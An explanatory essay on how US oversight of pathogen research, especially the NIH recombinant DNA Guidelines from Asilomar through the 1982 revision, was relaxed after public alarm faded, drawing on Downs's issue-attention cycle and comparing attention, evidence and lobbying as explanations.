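# Rollback of pathogen research oversight after attention to a crisis fades

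## How pathogen research is overseen and why oversight might fade

Pathogen research is laboratory work on the viruses, bacteria, fungi, parasites and toxins that cause disease. Scientists do it to learn how infections spread and to develop vaccines and drugs. But a worker may catch an infection and carry it out of the building, or someone may turn a pathogen into a weapon. Oversight means the rules that limit these dangers by setting which experiments are allowed, what kind of laboratory they require, and who must approve them first. In the United States, much of this oversight began after a trigger (an accident, an experiment or a public alarm), and some of it later shrank.

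Rollback is a reduction in what oversight covers, requires or enforces, whatever the reason. The term implies no blame, since a rule should be removed if the danger it addresses turns out to be imaginary. Rollback took different forms in three American cases. Between 1979 and 1982, the government relaxed its safety rules for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources and is usually put into a host cell. From 2014 to 2017, it paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The policy debate concerns work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or harmful. At several reviews, officials have also removed agents from the list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories with vetted staff may hold. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time,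 has since begun to prompt alarm and new rules, and the people writing those rules have reason to study why oversight of biological research was reduced.

### Who can restrain a laboratory, and who can lift the restraint

Most American rules match laboratory precautions to the supposed danger of an experiment. These sets of precautions are called containment levels, and they usually range from biosafety level 1, an ordinary teaching laboratory, to biosafety level 4, a sealed facility for the deadliest agents. A separate scale sorts microbes into risk groups 1 to 4 by how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. Work at a lower containment level is cheaper and faster, so much of the argument over rollback has been about containment levels.

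The weakest restraint is the kind scientists place on themselves, as molecular biologists did in 1974 when they postponed certain recombinant DNA experiments. Any laboratory can end its part in such an agreement by starting work, without a vote or an explanation. U.S. federal policy still relies on voluntary restraint for institutions that take no federal money. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) strongly encourages but does not require these institutions to set up equivalent reviews, and warns that not doing so may count against them if they ever apply for federal funding.

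The United States oversees pathogen research mostly through conditions on funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, issued safety rules for recombinant DNA in 1976. Institutions must follow these NIH Guidelines as a condition of funding. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, a chapter of its grants policy, requires every organisation that does such work to keep a standing Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC), the local body that reviews the experiments, staff and facilities. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants, but the Guidelines do not apply to companies that have no grants.

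The agency that wrote a funding condition can rewrite it. NIH normally publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, takes comments and then publishes the final text. NIH (2024) proposed one set of amendments in August 2023 and finalized them the following April, without a vote in Congress. A notice to grant holders (NIH, 2024) listed a 62-day comment period and an effective date of 30 September. NIH (2018) used the same process to propose removing from the Guidelines every role of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), the panel that had advised the NIH director on them. A policy can be undone even faster. NIH issued a notice on dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, and the University of Maine later told its researchers that the notice was no longer in effect because the government was revising its policy.

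The White House can also overrule the agencies, either to tighten oversight or to loosen it. The July 2026 policy, which grew out of a May 2025 executive order, replaced four earlier policies. One was the 2017 guidance behind the P3CO framework, the health department's procedure for reviewing proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A later president can revoke the 2025 order with another executive order.

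Regulations are harder to change. The select agent rules bind anyone who holds a listed agent, regardless of who funds the work. To loosen them, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments, and respond to them in a final rule that explains its reasons. A court can strike down a poorly justified change. The 2026 policy expressly leaves the select agent regulations unchanged.

Statutes rank highest among the forms of oversight. Only Congress can repeal one, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Congress can also write an end date into a law, or leave it in place but withhold the money to carry it out. Statute is the surest way to cover everyone. The U.S. government acknowledged in a footnote to the 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including private work, would require further legislation.

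These restraints depend on one another, so they are hard to rank by strength. Congress ordered the health and agriculture departments to keep a select agent list, but the departments decide by regulation what is on it, so they can shorten the list without any change to the statute. Funding conditions can also draw on a statute for enforcement. The 2026 policy requires grant recipients to confirm that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which a recipient who certifies falsely can owe far more than the grant.

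### Downs's cycle of attention

The best-known account of why public concern fades comes from the American economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that most "crises" in American domestic life follow changes in public interest more closely than changes in real conditions. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once the public takes an interest.
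2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after a dramatic series of events. People become frightened and, at the same time, confident that society can solve the problem soon.
3. Then people realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a great deal of money and would also take something away from groups that benefit from the present arrangement.
4. Intense public interest gradually declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others are bored. Usually another issue is entering its own stage of alarm by then.
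5. In the post-problem stage the issue drifts into a "twilight realm" of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs wrote that the institutions, programmes and policies a government may create during a period of public alarm "almost always persist and often have some impact" after the public has moved on. He added that a problem that has been through the cycle receives more attention and effort on average than one the public has yet to discover. His theory therefore predicts that attention will fade, but does not by itself predict that policies will be repealed. Attributing rollback to fading public interest requires a further explanation of how one leads to the other.

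Downs's own example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson's administration set up for its War on Poverty. It still existed in 1972, although poverty was no longer at the centre of public concern. President Nixon tried to abolish it the next year and failed. It became the Community Services Administration in 1974, and the Reagan administration finally dismantled it after studying why Nixon had not succeeded. The agency outlasted public interest by years, and it ended because people who were paying close attention campaigned deliberately against it.

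Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these tend to share three features: most people do not suffer from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it does not hold the public's interest for long. Laboratory risk fits the last two well enough, since research benefits patients, companies and scientists, and a laboratory where nothing happens makes no news. It fits the first oddly, because Downs had in mind harms that fall steadily on a minority, such as poverty, whereas a dangerous experiment hurts almost nobody for years and might then hurt nearly everybody. Between accidents, laboratory risk therefore lacks a suffering minority to keep public attention on it.

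### Peters and Hogwood's test

Downs offered the cycle as an observation, without quantitative data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, by the political scientists Peters and Hogwood (1985), looked for it in the structure of the federal government. They reasoned that a new bureau or office is a better sign of political attention than budget growth, which can result from inertia. Using the *United States Government Manual*, they recorded all 2,071 organisational changes between 4 March 1933 and 1 July 1982 and sorted them by decade and policy area, with fifteen areas and a category for the rest. They classed each change as an initiation (a new organisation), a succession (one organisation replacing another that dealt with a similar problem or clientele) or a termination (abolition with no replacement).

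Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade: public works in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s, health and energy in the 1970s. In the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, which had decades on both sides to compare, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. Peters and Hogwood concluded that government activity falls after its peak but stays above its starting level, much as Downs had said.

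They also compared the peaks with public opinion, using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The answers covered twelve policy areas. The organisational peak came in the same decade as the peak of public concern in seven of them, in the following decade in four, and earlier only in welfare.

After the first burst, organisations were usually replaced rather than terminated, which is the finding most relevant to rollback. In commerce, these replacements, or successions, rose from 38 percent of events in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. The published tables total 786 initiations and 973 successions, which leaves 312 terminations, about 15 percent of all events. The same subtraction gives a larger share of terminations in environmental policy, Downs's own subject, where they made up 11 of the 33 events and all occurred between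 1970 and 1982.

Peters and Hogwood gave four reasons why successions and terminations follow a burst of initiations, and boredom was not among them. The problem may have gone away. Governments that do a great deal in a hurry make mistakes they later have to repair. Sometimes developing a good policy requires replacing the organisation that runs it. Political priorities also change.

The study has limits when applied to pathogen research. It measures change by decade, which is coarse. Health, the closest policy area, peaked in the last decade of the data, so the study can't show what happened afterwards. A more serious limit is that an organisation can survive while its rules soften. Peters and Hogwood knew that policy can change without a matching change in structure, and gave the example of the Army Corps of Engineers, which changed its approach to the environment without much change to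 its structure. A count like theirs would miss almost all of the changes in recombinant DNA oversight, because NIH remained in place throughout while it rewrote its Guidelines.

Later political scientists shifted the argument from the public's attention to the government's. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* starts from the premise that governments, like people, have limited attention spans. This premise leads to the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy in any one field stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly and substantially. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones argue that feedback creates, destroys and reshapes policy institutions by alternately damping and amplifying change. During the stable periods, small groups of specialists, called policy subsystems, handle a field with little outside interest.

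The step missing from Downs's account may be that when the public loses interest, the rule remains, and the agency's staff and the people the rule binds settle its future among themselves. Adopting a rule may even speed the loss of interest, since people who see the government act can assume the problem is solved. A lobby may also have worked to draw attention away if, as *The Power of Economic Interests* argues, economic groups compete to make Congress look at one problem instead of another.

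### Four forms of rollback

Oversight can be rolled back without a repeal. The simplest way is to relax a rule's requirements, for instance by allowing the same experiment at a lower containment level. Oversight can also expire, when a rule reaches its end date or a pause runs out. Unlike other forms of rollback, expiry doesn't require anyone to argue for it, because whoever wants the rule to continue has to make the case.

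Replacing oversight with something narrower is harder to recognise, because the replacement is rarely narrower in every respect. In August 2026 NIH published a draft biosafety policy that would supersede the Guidelines. According to NIH (2026), the draft would extend oversight to toxins, prions and unmodified microbes that cause human disease, but would drop genetically modified plants. Committees now need NIH's approval to lower containment for any project, whereas under the draft they could decide for themselves about risk group 2 agents. Incident reports, which outsiders can now get through a freedom of information request, would go on a public website.

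One clause of the draft would let a single committee member approve certain research on the whole committee's behalf, which the Guidelines forbid. This would relax oversight of genetically modified organisms in risk group 1, but it would introduce review for unmodified microbes in risk group 2, which the Guidelines do not cover at all. Calling the whole draft a rollback or a tightening would therefore miss most of what it does, so each provision has to be judged separately.

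Oversight can weaken through lax enforcement even when the rules stay the same. Officials stop inspecting, refer few proposals for review or never impose a penalty, and the change shows up only in counts of inspections, referrals and penalties, if anyone publishes them. The wording of a rule can allow this from the start. Under the 2026 policy, researchers must attest whether their work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, and the federal review body "may" audit "up to 25%" of the negative answers each year. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could comply without auditing any.

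### Three explanations and what each predicts

There are three competing explanations for these changes. The first is that the public and politicians turned their attention elsewhere, and oversight decayed or was left to specialists. The second is that new evidence showed the risk to be low, which corresponds to the first of Peters and Hogwood's reasons, that the problem has gone away. The third is pressure from organised interests such as scientific societies, universities and companies, for whom the rules are a daily burden while the benefit is spread thinly over everyone else. Each explanation has different implications for when oversight is loosened and which parts are affected.

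| Explanation | When rules loosen | What loosens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost attention | After press coverage and hearings decline, with no new finding to prompt it | Whatever needs upkeep, dangerous and harmless work alike, mostly through expiry and weak enforcement | Officials loosen rules while the public is still watching, or only after long study |
| New evidence of low risk | After experiments, risk assessments or years of safety records | Only the work the evidence covers; other rules stay or tighten | Loosening comes before the data, or goes well beyond them |
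| Organised interests | After lobbying, or when rules start to threaten money or competitive position | Whatever costs organised groups most, regardless of its risk | Expensive rules survive sustained lobbying |

The timing of a rollback is weaker evidence of its cause than the choice of which rules to relax. Safety records take years to build up, and the public loses interest over the same years, so a rule relaxed five years after an alarm could reflect either evidence of safety or fading attention. If officials relaxed the rules for well-studied experiments but kept them for poorly understood ones that laboratories were just as eager to do, evidence probably influenced the decision. If they relaxed whichever rules were most expensive to follow, without any assessment, pressure from interested parties is the more likely cause. A new alarm provides a further test, because we would expect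 officials to restore rules that lapsed from neglect but mostly not those they had relaxed on good evidence.

Evidence and interests are the hardest to separate because the people who know most about a pathogen are usually the people whose work the rules restrict. When the 2026 policy came out, the American Society for Microbiology objected that its broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quoted the society's chief strategy officer, who wanted investment in safe facilities and training instead of a ban. This is expert judgement, but it is also what a society of microbiologists would be expected to want. Telling evidence from interests requires checking whether the data came from somebody with less at stake and whether officials ever refused the experts something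 they asked for.

The yardstick can be applied to NIH's August 2026 draft. While preparing it, NIH asked the public which research might need less oversight "based on accrued safety data", which matches the evidence explanation. The draft's selectivity mostly fits too, since first requests to lower containment for agents in risk groups 3 and 4 would still go to NIH. Lost attention is a less likely explanation, because the draft appeared a month after the White House had banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) also presented the draft as "removing red tape for low-risk research", which is what research institutions would lobby for. The removal of modified plants fits none of the three explanations well. It seems to follow from NIH's decision to limit the policy to human health risks, which is a matter of jurisdiction.

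## 1973 to 1978: strict recombinant DNA rules without a law

The Guidelines that NIH now proposes to replace go back to an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned in 1971. Berg intended to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and some early polio vaccine had contained it by accident. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and how Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, so he is writing partly about his own decisions.

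A conference that Berg helped to organise in January 1973 found no evidence that any virus under study caused cancer in people. Meanwhile, biologists were learning to cut and rejoin DNA from almost any source. Herbert Boyer described the method that June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, an annual gathering in New Hampshire, and two listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss its hazards. The discussion lasted about half an hour the next morning, in the final half-day of the conference. Those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem, and to publish their letter. They were acting on a conjecture about their own field's work, as no accident had happened and nobody had fallen ill.

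The Academy turned to Berg, who met with six colleagues in April 1974. Their report, published that July, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. One was adding genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria that lacked them, and the other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The group also asked for an NIH advisory committee, which became the RAC that October, and for an international meeting early in 1975.

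The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this voluntary moratorium as the first in the history of science and "universally observed". But the moratorium had to hold for only about seven months, in a field whose leaders mostly knew one another, and a meeting to reconsider it was already planned.

### Asilomar

The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg finalised the guest list of about 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. Most of the discussion was technical. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner argued for biological containment, which means using organisms so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

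On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained what might happen if the scientists failed to agree. One described negligence lawsuits and said the Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over recombinant DNA. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to finish. The organisers stayed up writing a statement under which most work could resume with safeguards and some experiments would wait. On the last day Berg called for a show of hands, and four or five people, including James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, voted against the statement. Lederberg had said he worried that the recommendations would become legislation. The RAC met for the first time the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

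The researchers at Asilomar had an interest in adopting some rules themselves, whereas organised interests are usually suspected of weakening rules. If the researchers had adopted none, outsiders would probably have written them.

### What the 1976 Guidelines required

The RAC finished drafting the Guidelines in December 1975, after three drafts. Fredrickson was new to the job and, by his own account, had barely heard of the enzymes involved. He insisted on a public hearing before issuing the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. The National Institutes of Health (1976) acknowledged that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions than the Guidelines did.

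Singer (1977), who had co-chaired the 1973 conference, set out the rules for fellow scientists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. She explained that the hazards were speculative, so containment was to start high and come down only when substantial relevant information justified it. NIH would review the rules at least once a year. Conditional rollback was therefore part of the original design.

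Each permitted experiment had two containment levels. The physical scale ran from P1 to P4, much like today's biosafety levels, with safety cabinets and controlled air pressure introduced at P2 and P3. The biological scale applied to work in *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human bowel. EK1 meant K-12 with standard vectors, the small DNA molecules that carry foreign genes into a cell. EK2 meant a weaker version that laboratory tests had shown could barely survive outside the lab. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals. Each kind of containment was meant to serve as a backup if the other failed.

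The Guidelines banned some experiments at any level of containment. Researchers could not use DNA from the more dangerous classes of pathogen or from cancer viruses of moderate risk, clone genes for very potent toxins, make a plant disease more virulent or widen its range, or release a recombinant organism into the environment. They could not give microbes drug resistance that might undermine treatment, unless the microbes were already known to acquire it naturally. They also could not grow more than ten litres of a recombinant organism known to make a harmful product, although the RAC could grant exceptions to this last rule. Singer concedes in her summary that the strictest containment might well have held these organisms, but the Guidelines treated the possible consequences of a failure as too great to risk. British guidelines of the same year prohibited nothing outright.

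Review came before the work started. The investigator estimated the hazard and proposed containment levels in the grant application. A local biohazard committee, the forerunner of the IBC, could certify that the laboratory had the right equipment. NIH's study sections, the panels of scientists that judge grant proposals, then checked the hazard estimate along with the science. Unresolved disagreements went to the RAC or to a small NIH office.

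### One experiment under the rules

Suppose that in January 1977 a biologist with an NIH grant wanted to break up all the DNA of a mouse, insert the pieces into *E. coli* K-12, and look for one gene. Biologists called this a "shotgun" experiment. The Guidelines treated it as riskier than work with a single purified gene because nobody knew what else was in the mixture.

A healthy mouse is not a listed pathogen and the biologist is not after a toxin gene, so the prohibitions do not apply. The required containment depends on where the DNA comes from. These are some of the levels that Singer lists for shotgun experiments in K-12:

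| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, monkeys and other primates | P4, or P3 with the stronger biological level | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Frogs, fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants (harmless) | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

The mouse experiment needs P3 and EK2. For EK2, the biologist must use a system that the NIH director has certified on the RAC's advice. By that month, the certified systems were one crippled bacterial strain with either of two plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA), or one modified virus that infects bacteria. The application then goes to the study section. If the work succeeds and the biologist can show that the bacteria carrying the chosen gene contain nothing harmful, later experiments with them may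 move down to P2 and EK1.

The same plan would have been nearly impossible with monkey DNA. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for certification, so the only option was a P4 laboratory, and few of those existed.

The table ranks animals largely by their closeness to humans, because primate genes or hidden primate viruses were thought most likely to have an effect in the human body. No experiment had shown this, and the National Institutes of Health acknowledged in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that confidence in the rules "rests essentially upon the judgment of scientists". Those scientists were mostly molecular biologists. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson later regretted that they had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

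The rules bound NIH's laboratories, grantees and contractors. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other agencies had applied them to their own grantees. Most companies without grants complied voluntarily.

### Why Congress passed no law

To close this gap in coverage, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked President Ford in July 1976 to extend the Guidelines to all research, public and private. Some towns tried to regulate the research themselves. *Asilomar Goes Underground* identifies Ann Arbor, Michigan, as the first municipality to try and Cambridge, Massachusetts, as the most visible. A committee of federal agencies concluded that only a statute could cover every laboratory in the country.

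Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research, the first in February 1977. Two committees in each house held extensive hearings that year, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for members of Congress. Proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to halting all recombinant DNA work until a risk assessment was complete.

Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, was the strictest to advance far in Congress. It began as a fairly mild administration proposal, which Kennedy rewrote. According to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, his version would have moved authority from the health department, NIH's parent, to an independent commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists. The commission would have set safety standards, licensed laboratories and employed 50 inspectors. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a magazine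 article hostile to the bill, put the maximum fine at $10,000 a day for each violation.

Scientific societies organised against the proposed law. Harlyn Halvorson, a recent president of the American Society for Microbiology, helped assemble a coalition of more than two dozen groups, including the Association of American Medical Colleges. They objected to the new bureaucracy, the penalties and the power of non-biologists. Halvorson also argued that in four years of experiments, inserting foreign DNA into bacteria had either reduced their ability to cause disease or left it unchanged. Some of those who had first raised the alarm now agreed. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that a law was advancing just as these scientists became convinced that the work was safe.

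But the societies did want a law that friendly officials would administer. Earlier in 1977 many researchers had asked Congress for a uniform national law because they feared different rules in every university town. Halvorson told Fields that a House subcommittee's bill met most of the coalition's principles. The bill kept authority in the health department, let the secretary adjust the standards, and gave researchers substantial representation on local committees.

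S. 1217 cleared its committee in July 1977 but then stalled. In October the Senate set it aside on the calendar at the request of Robert Byrd, the majority leader. In November a Senate subcommittee questioned NIH and researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, about a breach of the Guidelines. A team there had cloned the rat insulin gene in a vector that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the clones and started again with an approved vector. NIH had learned of the breach when a journalist called. The episode was awkward for those who argued that scientists could police themselves, but it did not bring a bill to the floor.

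H.R. 11192, a narrower House bill introduced in February 1978, would have applied the containment rules to everyone for two years while a commission studied what to do next. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo by Zimmerman from the staff of the subcommittee behind the bill, lists inspection powers, a $5,000 civil penalty and suspension of grants as means of enforcement. Fredrickson endorsed the bill. Both House committees that considered it had approved it by late April, but the full House never voted on it.

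The hardest fight over H.R. 11192 was about whether federal rules should pre-empt stricter local ones. Universities lobbied for strong pre-emption, and environmental groups lobbied against it. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard withdrew its support from an earlier House bill after an amendment weakened pre-emption, and that the chairman of the parent committee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. An aide to one opponent, quoted in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, said the university lobbied as effectively as any interest group.

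Accounts differ on why no law passed. Zimmerman, who worked on the legislation, blamed scientists who misunderstood administrative law and the many procedural amendments that stalled the 1977 bills. Fredrickson wrote that legislators lost enthusiasm after scientists and their organisations made strong appeals to Congress. A much later article, *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, attributes the outcome partly to the Guidelines, which worked well enough that a law seemed unnecessary.

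Fading attention is a poor explanation for the defeat of S. 1217. In 1977 committees were holding hearings, two sets of plaintiffs were suing NIH, and protesters were turning up at scientific meetings. Lobbying by organised interests explains more, since it was heaviest against the bill that went furthest towards outside control. New evidence was also strengthening the societies' case, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying would have achieved without it. The quarrel over local powers probably also mattered for H.R. 11192, because it divided people who agreed on the safety rules.

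A statute would not necessarily have kept the rules strict. H.R. 11192, which never became law, would have expired after two years and would have let the health secretary exempt experiments by simple order if they posed no significant risk. But it would also have covered private laboratories and required any revised rules to still be sufficient to protect health or the environment.

### The revision of December 1978

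While Congress argued, the Guidelines stayed "practically frozen", in Fredrickson's words, for two and a half years. NIH had promised in 1976 to revise them often but had set out no procedure for doing so. The level of detail made this worse. British officials had written minimum rules and left the rest to case-by-case judgement, but the RAC had assigned containment levels to experiments in such detail that a new finding about one kind of DNA meant amending the document. Researchers also resented needing NIH's approval for every change to a project already under way, although they were partly responsible for this because they had preferred review in Bethesda to review by their own institutions.

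The RAC began rewriting the rules in January 1977. It held a workshop on the safety of K-12 that June, published a draft in September and defended it at a two-day hearing in December. The health department's lawyers then became involved. NIH published a second draft in July 1978, with an environmental assessment, and the department's general counsel, Peter Libassi, chaired another hearing in September. Officials reviewed 170 letters and met environmentalists, drug companies and local biosafety committees. The final version took effect on 2 January 1979.

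The 1978 revision of the NIH guidelines exempted many experiments that NIH now judged harmless, lowered containment for others, and returned some responsibility to research institutions. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, also asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers over private laboratories. The most consequential part of the revision was a procedure for further changes. According to Johnson, anyone could propose changing or adding a section, but the proposal had to appear in the Federal Register at least 30 days before a meeting of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The RAC discussed the proposal and any public comments in open session, and the NIH director then decided.

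Critics of the research got changes to the RAC in return. Califano took over the appointment of its members from the NIH director, and on 29 December 1978 the committee gained 14 new members, six of them non-biologists. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and other scientists protested because they feared that laypeople would not understand the science. If anything, the change helped the scientists, because a mixed committee meeting in public was much harder to accuse of self-interest than a panel of molecular biologists relaxing its own rules.

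The new procedure made later changes easy because it allowed them to be proposed one at a time. The 1978 revision had been a complete rewrite, so every critic of recombinant DNA had a reason to attend the hearings. From 1979 a proposal could concern a single class of experiment in a single host, and it needed a month's notice, one meeting and one official's approval. Few people outside the field were likely to follow a series of such proposals. The same procedure could have been used to tighten the rules, but the researchers whose work the rules slowed down had the strongest reason to keep submitting proposals.

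Fredrickson said openly that one achievement of the revision was that the rules could now evolve in an orderly way, "even to their eventual elimination when the need passes". NIH republished the Guidelines in full in January 1980, November 1980 and July 1981, each time with lighter requirements.

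## 1979 to 1982: the recombinant DNA rules are relaxed

NIH regularly used the procedure it had adopted in December 1978 for changing the Guidelines. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) cites thirteen sets of changes between April 1979 and August 1982, about one every three months. Most were minor, but four accounted for the bulk of the loosening. By the third of these four, in July 1981, the most common kind of recombinant DNA experiment no longer had to meet any federal requirement.

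### Four revisions

The January 1980 revision concerned *E. coli* K-12, the host cell in about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies. NIH had already eased containment for K-12 a year earlier. The revision allowed most K-12 experiments to go ahead at P1 and EK1, the lowest physical and biological containment levels. According to Johnson, many investigators also no longer had to send NIH the details of their K-12 work and needed only to notify their IBC. In December 1979, the magazine *BioScience* reported under the headline "Trouble on the RAC" that the committee had split over the revision.

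In November 1980 NIH lowered physical containment for work in several other host cells. It also stopped registering or reviewing any experiment for which the Guidelines specified a containment level. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that about 97 percent of permitted experiments fell into that group.

The July 1981 revision began with a letter from IBC representatives. In response, the RAC voted to exempt most research in K-12 and a few other hosts from the Guidelines. The IBCs knew the work well from years of reading proposals, but the exemption would also spare them a good deal of paperwork. In addition, up to four-fifths of a committee's members could belong to the institution whose research it reviewed.

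In April 1982 NIH reorganised and simplified the whole set of recombinant DNA rules. This revision is best known for keeping the obligation to comply, which two prominent scientists had asked NIH to drop.

In 1977, the biologist who wanted to use K-12 to search all the DNA of a mouse for one gene needed a P3 laboratory and a specially weakened EK2 strain. From January 1980, the same biologist could use ordinary K-12 in the kind of laboratory where a hospital grows bacteria from its patients.

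| Rules | Containment for the mouse experiment | Who had to know about it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | P3 and EK2 | The local committee and NIH, both before the start |
| January 1979 | Lower than in 1976 | The IBC approved it; NIH kept a record and reviewed the IBC's decision |
| January 1980 | P1 and EK1 | The IBC only |
| November 1980 | P1 and EK1 | The IBC only |
| July 1981 | None required | Nobody |
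| April 1982 | None required | Nobody |

The November 1980 revision did not affect the mouse experiment, but it did affect work in less familiar hosts, which until then had still been recorded at NIH. Outside reviewers had sometimes caught mistakes. The Office of Technology Assessment describes one application to the RAC that did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin. A committee member who knew the species pointed this out, and the RAC rejected the application. Cloning genes for such toxins was still forbidden after November 1980, but the ban worked only if someone noticed the toxin, and an IBC could have as few as five members.

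The rollback affected enforcement as well as containment levels. By 1981 there were about 200 local committees, and NIH did little to check how they were using their new responsibility. The summary chapter of *Impacts of Applied Genetics* describes NIH's monitoring of compliance as "virtually nonexistent" and the recent amendments as the "virtual abolition" of federal monitoring.

### Companies and the ten-litre limit

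The rules for industrial production loosened too, with less evidence to support the change. The Guidelines barred cultures of more than ten litres unless NIH was satisfied that the recombinant DNA was well understood and free of harmful sequences. Many companies voluntarily submitted their plans. In September 1979 the RAC began reviewing industrial applications, and NIH later approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, among others.

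A year later the RAC stopped asking applicants for details of their containment equipment and left each company's own IBC to decide whether the plant met the standard. RAC working groups could visit, but only to gather information. The RAC had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981.

In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, in favour of making the Guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH funding. Califano, the health secretary, continued with a voluntary scheme instead, and NIH added it to the Guidelines in January 1980. Patricia King, a lawyer on the RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee was giving companies its approval without having any authority over them.

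In practice the danger may have been small. Drug companies already took similar precautions to keep their products uncontaminated, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no sign that companies were breaking the rules. But the committee had simplified its review of large-scale work while members were saying that they did not understand such work well enough. This is easier to explain by the companies' wishes or NIH's dislike of regulating than by new evidence of low risk. NIH's director told the RAC in June 1980 that the agency must avoid the role of regulator.

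### A proposal to make the rules voluntary

In April 1981 the RAC considered a proposal from David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to turn the Guidelines into a voluntary code of laboratory practice. Both men had been at Asilomar, and Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had helped to organise it. Their plan kept the list of prohibited experiments, but it lowered the physical containment required for most other experiments and removed every penalty for ignoring the rules.

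The rules that critics wanted to make voluntary were already light. By early 1981 researchers could do about 85 percent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels, and fewer than 15 percent needed advance approval from an institutional biosafety committee. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had no laboratories of its own, judged the remaining requirements reasonable. Even light paperwork was a waste if the work was safe, but a voluntary code would have made the rules optional for all experiments, including those that nobody was calling safe, and not only for the ones nearly everyone considered safe.

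The RAC referred the question to a working group under Susan Gottesman, a molecular biologist at the National Cancer Institute. The group met twice that summer and rejected voluntary rules, but suggested dropping the detailed requirements for who sat on an IBC. In September Baltimore offered a compromise, which the RAC modified and published for comment on 4 December. This version was looser than the original in one respect, because it removed the prohibitions and only admonished researchers not to clone toxin genes or put drug resistance into organisms that lacked it.

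Three days later NIH published an alternative at Gottesman's request. Her proposal would keep the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and would still require NIH or an IBC to review certain experiments beforehand. In February 1982 the RAC chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3. NIH accepted it and published the new Guidelines on 21 April.

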